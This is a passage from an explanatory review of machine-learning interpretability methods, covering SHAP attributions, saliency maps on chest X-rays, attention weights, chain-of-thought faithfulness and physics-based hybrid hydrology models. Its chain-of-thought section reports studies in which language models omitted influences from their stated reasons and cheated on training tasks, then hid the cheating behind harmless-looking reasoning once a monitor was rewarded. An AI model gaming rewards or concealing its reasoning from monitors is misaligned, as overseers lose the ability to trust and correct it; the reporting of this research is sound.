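Attributions also help developers find mistakes. If the top input in a model that predicts loan defaults is the fee charged by a debt collector, the developer can see within minutes that the input leaks the outcome, which might have taken days to spot in 300 trees. The attribution doesn't need to be exact, because the developer will check the data. A chart without suspicious inputs, however, is weak evidence that the model has no faults.

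Researchers can also check attributions by intervention. For example, running model A for the storm on dry soil shows that it does not use wetness, even if a chart attributes 9 mm to wetness. Sarpong and Commey describe a stricter test in which, unlike in the lending study, the right answer is known. Bastings and colleagues developed it for models that classify text. The researcher plants a shortcut in the training data, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the attribution method ranks it near the top.

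Oh goes further and defends post-hoc explanations as a way to learn about the world. He argues that scientists often learn from simplified accounts, as long as they treat the result as a hypothesis and test it against evidence. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), a hydrology study, illustrates how this could work. The researchers used a physics-based simulator to generate data on soil moisture and water movement during a 12-day event in a small Chinese river basin. They trained an LSTM to predict the movement at each point from the moisture around it, then used a SHAP-based method to measure how much the neighbouring points contributed to each prediction.

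Near the river, the contribution of soil moisture to sideways flow jumped about two hours after the rain began, around the time the river started to rise sharply. Ye and colleagues interpret the jump as the moment when separate patches of wet ground joined up and began to drain to the river together. They compared this with the simulator's maps, where the main channel became fully connected only at about that time.

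The comparison with the maps makes their interpretation believable, which the attributions alone would not have done. The evidence is still only a match in timing during one event in a simulated basin. They could use the simulator to test the idea directly by blocking the sideways flow and checking whether the river still rises.

### What a SHAP plot allows an author to write

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement from applied papers that attributions do not support without strong extra assumptions. Two are plainly wrong. The third is that an input caused the prediction. Rejecting it is arguably too strict, since changing an input can change a model's output, and a researcher can show this by running the model.

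In model A, rainfall has an attribution of 18 mm, but another millimetre of rain would add only 0.6 mm to the prediction, so an attribution is not the effect of raising an input by one unit. Nor is it always the amount by which the prediction would fall if the input returned to normal. Suppose a model predicts flow as rainfall times wetness, and compare the storm with a day that has 20 mm of rain and a wetness of 0.2. The prediction rises from 4 to 25 mm, and SHAP gives each input half of the rise, or 10.5 mm. If rainfall alone went back to 20 mm, however, the prediction would fall by 15 mm, because each millimetre of rain adds more flow when wetness is higher.

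The other unsupported statement is that one input matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. For the same river, storm and record, interventional SHAP assigns all the credit to rainfall in model A and all of it to wetness in model B, so the difference must come from the models.

After running interventional SHAP on model A, an author could correctly write, "The model's prediction for that day is 18 mm above its average over the record, and rainfall accounts for all of that difference and soil wetness for none of it." It would be incorrect to write, "Rainfall added 18 mm to the river that day, and soil wetness had no effect on the flow."

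The same goes for loans. A SHAP plot can show that an applicant's interest rate raised the model's log-odds of default by 0.7 compared with the average applicant. It may well be true that a lower rate would make this applicant less likely to default, but that claim needs evidence about borrowers.

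## Interpretable because the model shows where it looked or writes out its reasons

Attributions for the 18 inputs of a loan model fit in a short list. A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, so researchers usually show the attributions as colours over the image, in a heatmap or saliency map. For models that read a sequence, such as a year of weather, they often chart the attention weights. Language models can write out reasons for their answers. Specialists can easily read all three displays and tell at once whether one looks sensible, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it matches what the model did.

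### How a heatmap is made

The simplest heatmap uses gradients. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a score $S$ for pneumonia. For each pixel $x_i$, the gradient $\partial S/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Pixels with large gradients get strong colours. Like LIME's weights, gradients are slopes, so if the score has already levelled off, they can be close to zero even for a shadow that matters a great deal.

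Grad-CAM, a popular method in medical imaging, works with larger areas. By its last convolutional layer, a network has reduced the image to a coarse grid, perhaps 14 by 14 cells. In each cell it records how strongly each of several hundred learned patterns is present. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ and $N$ is the number of cells, Grad-CAM calculates

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

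The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how much pattern $k$ raises the score, and $M_{ij}$ is the heatmap's value in each cell. Software then stretches the grid over the X-ray. If the image is 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, which is too coarse to outline a small nodule.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a saliency map changes when a network loses what it has learned. They randomized the weights of a network trained on photographs, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights can't recognize a bird, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

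Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values when calculating the gradient, stayed almost the same however many layers were random. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model, and found them strikingly similar.

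Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. Their maps still showed the outline of the bird after several layers had been randomized, even though the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. A person looking only at the picture could easily have missed the difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much we can learn from testing whether a saliency map depends on the model. It repeated the test on specially built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed too. A method's result can therefore depend on the task, and the test may be too weak to rank the methods that pass. Passing is still a reasonable minimum requirement, since a map that doesn't depend on the model can't explain it.

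### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' judgement on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people agree with each other. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods.

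One score measured the overlap between the map's hot area and the reference outline, and the other counted a hit if the hottest point fell inside the outline. On average, Grad-CAM scored about a quarter lower than the radiologists on overlap and 29% lower on hits. It did worst on small or irregular findings, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76% lower than theirs. For two findings, though, its overlap was better than the radiologists'.

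The network was excellent at detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only about 36% of the time. The network could have detected devices from something else in the image, or it could have used the device while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues point out that their data can't show whether the model or the map is at fault. A hospital that uses the map to test the model might therefore reject a model that works properly.

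### Heatmaps at a new hospital

A heatmap could still be useful if it warned doctors about wrong predictions. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Where radiologists had marked the same findings, the hottest point of the better network's Grad-CAM map was in the right place 58% of the time, compared with 89% for the radiologists.

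For each finding that a network flagged, Chapagai and colleagues divided the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image. A score of 1 means that the heat was no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere. For the better network, DenseNet-121, between 47% and 64% of flags were wrong, depending on the hospital. Fewer than 3% of its flags scored below 1, so nearly all the maps pointed to the chest, and typical scores were similar whether the flag was correct or wrong.

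The network's own confidence was a better warning. The table shows what would happen if a hospital kept only half of DenseNet-121's flags.

| Flags kept | Wrong flags, NIH | Wrong flags, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| Half with the most heat on the chest | 64.8% | 50.3% |
| Half with the highest confidence | – | 42.1% |

In Hanoi, choosing by heat helped somewhat, but less than choosing by confidence. At the NIH, it made results slightly worse. Adding the heat score to an error detector based on confidence did not meaningfully improve its AUC at any site, and the results rule out a gain of more than 0.011.

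Both networks had passed the randomization test, so their maps did depend on what they had learned. Part of the explanation lies in how DenseNet-121 calculates its score. It averages each pattern over the grid and adds up the averages with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$:

$$S = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The expression in the last brackets is the class activation map, which is the Grad-CAM map before scaling and the removal of negative values. The map is the score broken down by location, so it can show which cells the score came from, but it isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

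The study measured only how much heat fell on the chest. A radiologist might catch an error that this measure misses, such as heat at the top of a lung when the suspected fluid is at the bottom. Even so, the result weakens a common kind of evidence, that heatmaps fall on the relevant part of the body. For example, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a network that classifies lung disease, and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review can't show whether maps for wrong predictions would have looked less convincing.

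### How heatmaps helped to expose COVID-19 shortcuts

Heatmaps have been more useful for finding why a model fails. Early in the pandemic, many papers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee suspected that these networks had learned shortcuts, according to their computer science school at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021). Researchers had often taken all their COVID-19 cases from one collection of images and all their other cases from another, so a network could do well just by recognizing which collection an image came from.

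DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. The networks performed well on new images from the same collections, but the Allen School reports that their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied on the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, in addition to or instead of the lungs.

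Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the team first noticed a drop in performance on new data, rather than a problem in the maps, and then looked for the shortcuts. The team also audited hundreds of networks on thousands of X-rays. Most applied papers print only a handful of images, and Janizek warned that a network may appear to behave well on that few, with the problems becoming clear only across many.

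When a heat map highlights a letter "R" on an X-ray, researchers can cover the letter and see whether the prediction changes. A highlight on the lungs is much less informative. DeGrave gives the example of a system that detects signs of old age in an X-ray and rates COVID-19 as more likely because of them. Those signs are visible in the chest, so the map could highlight exactly the area a doctor would examine, even though the network had detected no sign of infection.

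### Attention weights

Papers on river-flow and price forecasting often call a model interpretable because it uses attention. An attention layer gives each step in a sequence a weight $a_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the steps into a weighted average:

$$c = \sum_t a_t h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's internal state at step $t$, and the prediction depends on $c$. A weight of 0.8 on Monday does not necessarily mean that Monday's weather accounts for 80% of the forecast.

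A chart of attention weights can highlight the wrong day. Suppose a storm hits on Monday and an LSTM carries information about it through Tuesday and Wednesday, so that all three states have the value 30. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 30, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A chart of the first set highlights Monday and a chart of the second highlights Wednesday, although the prediction is the same and Monday's rain produced it in both cases.

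Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found similar behaviour in real models in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained networks with attention to classify texts, including hospital notes, and found that each word's weight generally agreed only weakly with its gradient and with the effect of deleting the word. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for very different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights, and argued that a chart of the original weights therefore can't be taken as the reason for the prediction.

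Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the trained network unchanged, which doesn't show that any network would learn to produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that making all the weights equal hardly reduced accuracy on some datasets. Attention contributed little to accuracy on those datasets, so they were poor tests of whether it explains anything.

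Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights, which worked better on some datasets than on others. They also gave various sets of weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The original weights helped this model more than the deliberately altered ones did, which suggests that they contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what a reader wants from an explanation.

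The storm example is consistent with both papers. The model does use the weights in its calculation, but it applies them to internal states rather than the original inputs. A hydrologist who wants to claim that Monday's rain drove the forecast should remove that rain from the inputs and rerun the model.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran this kind of test on medical models that answer questions about X-rays. They covered each of 256 squares of an image in turn and measured how much the answer shifted. For the standard version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, the correlation between a square's attention and its measured effect was −0.10 on one dataset and +0.06 on another. Both are so close to zero that the attention map is almost no help in identifying which parts of the X-ray affected the answer.

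Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time, so a heatmap of the image could explain almost nothing about its answers.

Covering parts of an image is also an imperfect test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the results. One likely reason is that the network has never seen a scan with a blank square. Sadanandan and Behzadan used grey squares, but they also tried other fillings and found no positive correlation for MedGemma with any of them.

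### Written reasons that leave out the cause

Language models can write out a series of steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A medical model might list a patient's fever, cough and X-ray findings before it diagnoses pneumonia. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such text is not enough to explain how the model reached its answer unless someone has checked it.

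Much of the evidence against trusting written reasons comes from experiments in which researchers planted an influence on the answer. Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. Their written reasons never mentioned the pattern and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

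In a later experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues inserted a suggested answer into the prompt. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the suggestion, it acknowledged doing so about 25% of the time. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava have argued that a chain of thought can describe real steps in the calculation without mentioning the suggestion, so these rates may exaggerate the problem. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

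Other researchers have compared the written steps with the model's internal calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate with memorized sums. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description left out part of what the model had done.

These experiments used puzzles and exam questions, but a bank could run a similar test on loan files. Suppose a file contains a colleague's note that reads "probably decline", and the model recommends rejection with written reasons that mention only the applicant's debts. The bank could delete the note and run the file again. If the model then recommends approval, the note affected the decision even though the written reasons left it out.

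### How many papers rely on written reasons

Barez and colleagues also measured how often researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned the technique in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. GPT-4o read extracts from each paper and rated the paper's claims on a five-level scale. The table combines the two lowest levels.

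| Role of the written reasoning | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No claim that it explains the model, or only a passing one | 63.1% |
| Shown to people as an explanation, but nothing else depends on it | 15.2% |
| Treated as an account of the model's process in the paper's method | 18.6% |
| Used to support safety, oversight or deployment | 3.1% |

The last two groups together make up 21.7% of the papers. Their methods or safety arguments would fail if the written reasons did not reflect how the model worked. These groups account for 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 papers in law and finance. Thirteen papers are too few for a reliable percentage, since 3 out of 13 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 54%.

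The 21.7% is probably too high. A person rated 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's ratings, and the two agreed to within one level on 80%. That is a loose standard, because when two ratings differ by one level, one can count toward the 21.7% while the other doesn't. GPT-4o placed 10 of the 100 papers in the top two levels when the person did not, and the person thought nine of those made no claim at all. If the same happened across all 1,000 papers, the true share would be nearer 12%, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged in the top two levels.

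### Why written reasons can still be useful

A doctor may be able to use a written reason even if the model reached its diagnosis in another way. If the text cites a low oxygen level and a rash, the doctor can check both and judge whether they support the diagnosis. The text is then an argument about the patient, and its value depends on the medical evidence. Barez and colleagues accept that this can help, but warn that doctors may trust a fluent argument too much and that such an argument can hide systematic errors in the model.

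They also consider the objection that people often give inaccurate reasons for their own decisions, so it is unfair to demand more from a model. They answer that institutions can question people and check their accounts against documents, while many papers accept a model's account without checking it. Researchers can also inspect and alter a model's internal states, which they can't do with a doctor.

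The best argument for keeping written reasons is that they help people monitor a model. They can be incomplete and still be useful for this, as long as they sometimes reveal a problem. Baker and colleagues found that chains of thought could reveal when a model was cheating on its tasks to get a higher score in training. On hard tasks, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer, which makes it harder to leave out the important ones.

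Signs of a problem in the model's written reasoning are therefore worth investigating, but their absence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. That evidence is even weaker if developers train the model to satisfy the monitor. When Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for chains of thought that looked acceptable, it learned to write harmless-looking reasons while continuing to cheat.

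## Interpretable because the structure follows domain theory

Some researchers build a model from parts that had a meaning before training began. Hydrologists use simulated stores of water, medical researchers use named findings, and lenders use rules about whether an input may raise or lower the result. This avoids a problem with heatmaps, attention weights and written reasons, which all describe networks whose internal numbers have no agreed meaning.

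### Buckets that a network adjusts every day

A bucket model treats a river basin as one or more stores of water. The amount $S$ in each store changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}$$

In a model that treats a basin as a single bucket, the inflow is rain, and the outflow is evaporation plus the river's flow $Q$. A common rule for the flow is $Q = S/k$, where $S$ is the water in the bucket and $k$ is a number of days. If the bucket holds 100 mm and $k$ is 20 days, the river carries 5 mm that day. If 10 mm of rain falls and 2 mm evaporates, the bucket ends the day with 103 mm. The calculation accounts for all the water and is easy to follow.

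Practical models use several buckets. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with five: one each for snow, soil, and the fast, medium and slow routes to the river. Eight parameters like $k$ control how water moves between them. Hydrologists normally fit one value of each parameter to a basin's past flows and keep it fixed.

In the hybrid model, an LSTM takes the weather and the basin's fixed properties as input and sets new values for all eight parameters each day. The buckets then use these values to calculate the flow. Researchers train the whole system on river flow alone, without target values for the parameters. They also call such hybrids differentiable models, because training requires the derivative of the predicted flow with respect to each parameter.

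The hybrid is supposed to be interpretable because its stores are named and its water balances, so a hydrologist can read off how wet the soil is. The equations guarantee the water balance, but the store was named "soil" before training, and it takes evidence to show that it still behaves like soil afterwards.

### A deliberately wrong structure

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested this on 669 British basins by replacing the five sensible buckets with two worse structures. One had a single bucket. The other was deliberately unrealistic, with rain entering the slow groundwater store first, then the medium store, then the soil, before flowing into the river.

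| Structure | Median NSE, fixed parameters | Median NSE, parameters set by LSTM | Hybrid's soil-moisture correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sensible buckets | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| One bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Nonsensical order | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| No buckets (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | – |

With fixed parameters, the structures rank as a hydrologist would expect, and the sensible one leads the nonsensical one by 0.25 in NSE. When the LSTM sets the parameters, that lead shrinks to 0.04, and the single bucket does best of the three. The nonsensical hybrid also beats the fixed-parameter sensible model in 60% of the basins. A high NSE is therefore very weak evidence that a hybrid's buckets are in the right order, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues warn against using accuracy alone to compare theories of how a basin works.

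Supporters of hybrids often point to quantities that the model predicts without having trained on them. The last column of the table shows how closely the soil store followed soil moisture in ERA5-Land, a partly model-based reconstruction of past land conditions. A correlation of 0.86 is weak evidence that the soil store represents soil, because the nonsensical hybrid reached 0.85. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, which every version receives as inputs. The correlations are also slightly inflated, because ERA5-Land covers four depths and they report the one that gave the highest correlations.

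### How the network gets around the equations

The single bucket shows why the structure barely limits the prediction, even though $Q = S/k$ holds every day. With 100 mm of water and a fixed $k$ of 20 days, the flow has to be 5 mm. A network that can change $k$ every day can produce almost any flow $q$ by setting $k = S/q$. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues allowed values of $k$ from 1 to 500 days, so this bucket could release anything from 0.2 mm to all 100 mm. The true flow isn't an input, but the network can learn to predict flow from the weather, as a plain LSTM does, and set $k$ to match.

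Conservation of water is a stronger constraint, but it also leaves the network some freedom. In the single-bucket hybrid, the network also sets a factor between 0 and 1.5 that multiplies evaporation, so it can remove surplus water as evaporation, which river gauges don't measure. It cannot create water, so if the rainfall record is too low, it can only reduce evaporation. This probably explains why the five-bucket hybrid had an NSE below 0 in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the plain LSTM. The version with fixed parameters also had some of its worst results in 37 of those 44 basins, which suggests faulty input data.

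The network can even switch a store off. In the five-bucket model, the water leaving the soil is

$$\text{outflow} = \text{inflow} \times \left(\frac{S}{S_{\max}}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the most the soil can hold and $\beta$ is another parameter. Suppose the soil holds 80 mm, $\beta$ is 2 and 10 mm of rain arrives. If the capacity is 400 mm, only 0.4 mm passes through and the soil keeps the rest. If the network lowers the capacity to 80 mm, the fraction becomes 1 and all 10 mm passes straight through, as though the soil were not there.

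*When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) examined similar hybrids for the same British dataset and found something close to this in a real basin. The nonsensical hybrid's soil capacity stayed almost equal to the soil's contents, averaging about 84 mm, compared with 399 mm in the fixed-parameter version. Its groundwater store also stayed nearly constant, so the three stores in a row behaved roughly like one store with a delay.

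In the same basin, the sensible hybrid stopped using its groundwater store. Its predicted flows still looked much like those of the fixed-parameter model, so a hydrologist who compared only the flow charts would not have noticed. The hybrid's groundwater level still had the right name and units, but it played almost no part in the prediction.

### Measuring the network's effort

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also wanted a measure that would work for every basin. They reasoned that if the buckets described a river perfectly, the network would never need to change the parameters. They first tested this on artificial flows from a known one-bucket model. Given the same structure, the network found the three true parameter values and held them almost constant. It also predicted the flow almost perfectly when given a wrong structure, but it varied the parameters from day to day.

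Their measure of variation is entropy:

$$H = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx$$

Here $p(x)$ describes how often a quantity takes each value $x$ over time. Entropy is low when the values cluster tightly and high when they spread out. For a quantity spread evenly over a range of width $w$, it equals $\log w$, so halving the range lowers it by 0.69. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues calculated it for the LSTM's 64 internal numbers together, because the structures have different numbers of parameters and comparing those would be unfair. Their baseline was a plain LSTM of the same size. A helpful structure should do some of the LSTM's work and so lower the entropy below that baseline.

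Measured by entropy, adding buckets usually made the network's task harder. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, and the sensible hybrid had the lowest in only eight basins. The median entropy was −151 for the plain LSTM, −128 for the nonsensical hybrid, −113 for the sensible one and −111 for the single bucket (negative values are normal for this kind of entropy).

Low entropy doesn't show that a network uses its buckets as intended, though. The nonsensical hybrid probably did best of the three because its structure was the easiest to turn into something else. High entropy can come from bad rainfall data as well as from a bad structure. The comparison is also clearest when all the models predict equally well, which these didn't. The bypassed stores are more direct evidence against the labels, but Álvarez Chaves and colleagues traced them in detail in only one basin,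 and nobody knows yet how common they are.

### What the buckets still provide

The strongest point in favour of the sensible hybrid is that its soil store behaved much as it would have without the network. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.96 between soil moisture in the hybrid and in the same buckets with fixed parameters. They still concluded that adjusting the parameters daily partially compromises physical interpretability.

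They also charted the parameters in two basins. In one, the soil parameters followed the seasons, holding back more water in dry periods and releasing more in wet ones, which makes physical sense. In the other, most parameters jumped from day to day. The network also helped more in this second basin, raising the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90. Two basins are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network improves predictions by overriding the buckets.

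A hybrid model also outputs soil moisture, evaporation and groundwater directly. To get soil moisture from a plain LSTM, researchers have to train a probe, a small extra model that estimates it from the network's internal values. However, one probe's estimates matched ERA5-Land slightly better than the hybrid's did.

The buckets may also help in places without data. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*. They divided the United States into seven regions and predicted each one using models trained on the other six. The hybrids predicted daily flow better than an LSTM did. Their evaporation also kept a realistic seasonal cycle when compared with satellite estimates, partly because the buckets receive a temperature-based estimate of how much water the air could take up.

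Feng and colleagues argue that conservation usefully restricts the model even when its parameters are flexible. Over many years, rain must equal evaporation plus river flow, so any parameter change that raises evaporation must also lower river flow, a constraint that an LSTM doesn't have.

### Storms larger than any in the record

The best evidence for buckets concerns extreme rain. A plain LSTM calculates flow from its internal numbers $h_i$ with fixed weights:

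$$Q = b + \sum_i w_i h_i \quad\text{with}\quad -1 < h_i < 1, \quad\text{so}\quad Q < b + \sum_i |w_i|$$

The prediction can't exceed that sum, however much it rains. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss basins and found that the limit was 73 mm a day, although the training data contained a flood of 183 mm. In practice, the LSTMs never predicted more than 60 mm, even when the researchers fed them 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days. A larger network trained on both Swiss and US basins reached 110 mm.

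They compared the LSTMs with a hybrid that averages the flows from 16 copies of HBV, a widely used bucket model. An LSTM sets the copies' 210 parameters. They then replaced real heavy rain in 25 basins with storms expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The 300-year storm brought 43% more rain in a day than the 50-year storm. For the event with the most runoff in each basin, the hybrid's predicted flow rose by 48% and the LSTM's by 25%. In the three basins that reacted most, the LSTM's predicted flow rose by only 6%.

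Hydrologists usually expect a larger share of the rain to reach the river in a bigger storm, because the ground fills up. The hybrid came much closer to that expectation than the LSTM. But there are no flow measurements for these artificial storms, so the test can show which model behaves more plausibly but not which is more accurate. On real data the LSTM was better, with a median NSE of 0.84 against 0.79 for the hybrid. It also had a smaller error on the 201 actual heavy-rain events that Baste and colleagues later replaced with artificial ones.

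The hybrid behaves well because its LSTM also stops responding to extra rain, which keeps the parameters roughly the same as the storm grows. The bucket structure then has the most influence, and it acts like an ordinary bucket model, in which more rain produces more flow.

### Setting the parameters once

If adjusting the parameters daily causes the trouble, one remedy is to keep them fixed. *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models* (Poudel and Steinschneider, 2026) makes this case using 531 US basins. A simple network calculates the bucket parameters once from 30 fixed properties of a basin, such as climate, slope and soil. With 16 parameter sets run in parallel and averaged, this model had a median NSE of 0.71, the same as a version that used an LSTM to calculate the parameters.

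Their LSTM also kept one set of parameters throughout the test period. For a hybrid that resets some parameters daily, they cite an earlier result of 0.732 on similar US data. Fixing the parameters therefore seems to lower the score by about 0.02, but it lets hydrologists inspect them with the tools they already use for bucket models. However, the 0.71 depends on averaging 16 models, each with its own simulated soil and groundwater. A single set of buckets with fixed parameters scored only 0.63. Poudel and Steinschneider acknowledge that nobody knows whether the individual models are realistic or only their average is.

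The network that sets the parameters is still a black box. Poudel and Steinschneider shuffled the basin descriptions, so that a desert basin might be paired with the climate and soil data of a wet forest, and retrained the model.

| What the simple network received | Median NSE, training basins in other years | Median NSE, new basins |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 properties | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Properties shuffled between basins | 0.68 | 0.47 |
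| Latitude and longitude only | 0.64 | 0.62 |

In the training basins, false descriptions worked almost as well as true ones, presumably because any unique set of numbers identifies a basin and lets the network learn suitable parameters for it. In new basins, a pair of coordinates worked almost as well as all 30 properties. So even when the network maps a soil property to a drainage parameter, it may be using the soil property mainly as a proxy for the basin's location.

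### Mass-conserving perceptrons

A stricter design removes the outside network altogether and makes the stores themselves learn. The mass-conserving perceptron is a unit whose internal number $X_t$ is an amount of stored water. In its simplest form, it follows the rule

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + U_t - G^O_t X_t - G^L_t X_t$$

Here $U_t$ is the rain, and the gates $G^O_t$ and $G^L_t$ are the shares of the stored water that go to the river and to evaporation. If the store holds 100 mm and the gates are 0.05 and 0.02, it sends 5 mm to the river and loses 2 mm to the air. Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, give an example of a learned gate:

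$$G^O_t = \sigma(b + a\tilde{X}_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{X}_t$ is the store's own content on a standard scale. Training sets $a$ and $b$, which then stay fixed, and no outside network adjusts the gate from day to day to match a target. The same wetness therefore always releases the same share of water, and a hydrologist can plot the whole relationship as one curve and judge whether it makes sense.

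These models can also be accurate. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* reports performance comparable to LSTMs across 513 US basins, with a separate model for each basin. Farmani and colleagues added physical processes to a single unit one at a time in 15 basins. Letting water drain downwards out of the soil improved predictions in dry and snowy basins but worsened them in rainy ones. This may reflect a real difference in how the basins work, or the extra outlet may compensate for errors in the rainfall data. The flow record alone can't rule out the second explanation.

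The design becomes harder to interpret as researchers improve its accuracy. In *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations*, Wang and Gupta (2024) got good predictions from networks that let each store's gates depend on how full all the other stores are, but a single curve can no longer describe each gate. Their preferred network also sends all the rain to every store and takes a weighted average of the results, so its stores are closer to alternative versions of the basin than to places within it.

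Wang and Gupta also question whether the water should balance at all. Each store in a model can balance exactly, but a basin's measured rain and flow often don't, because gauges miss some rain and groundwater can cross the basin's boundary. A model that conserves water perfectly can therefore be wrong about such a basin. In earlier work, Wang and Gupta found that relaxing conservation in a one-store model improved its predictions of low flow.

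### Named findings in medical models

In medicine, a concept bottleneck model first predicts named clinical findings and then predicts the outcome from those findings alone. For a chest X-ray, it might score "shadow in the lung" and "fluid around the lung" between 0 and 1 and calculate the probability of pneumonia from the two scores. A doctor can check the scores against the image and correct any that are wrong.

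The weakness is that a score can carry more information than its name suggests, which machine learning researchers call leakage. Suppose a model uses one finding, with score $c$, and calculates

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = -9 + 10c$$

Suppose also that the hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and that the network has learned to recognize its images. The network gives a lung shadow a score of 0.90 on an ordinary scan and 0.99 on a portable one. The doctor sees "shadow: present" both times, but the estimated probability of pneumonia is 50% for the first patient and 71% for the second. The second decimal place of the score has carried information about the type of scanner through the bottleneck.

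Leakage also spoils the doctor's corrections. If the doctor agrees that the first image shows a shadow and enters a 1, the estimate rises from 50% to 73%, even though the doctor only confirmed what the model had already found.

Training both halves of the model together encourages this, because the network gets a better diagnosis by hiding useful information in the scores. Training the first half alone and then freezing it removes the incentive. Levinkopf and colleagues do this in their flood model, which is a relative of the concept bottleneck. Its first half turns the LSTM's internal state into probabilities $p$ for the six flood concepts, and its second half calculates the flow as

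$$\hat{y} = W(x_s)\cdot p + b(x_s)$$

The weights $W$ and the constant $b$ depend only on the basin's fixed properties $x_s$.

Freezing doesn't remove information that the scores contain. Within one basin, $W$ and $b$ are the same for every flood. If each flood belonged entirely to one concept, the model could predict only six different flows for that basin. Any finer distinction, such as between a large snowmelt flood and a larger one, has to come from the exact probabilities. A reader who sees "80% Delayed Snowmelt" will take the 80% as describing the type of flood, but it may also encode the flood's size.

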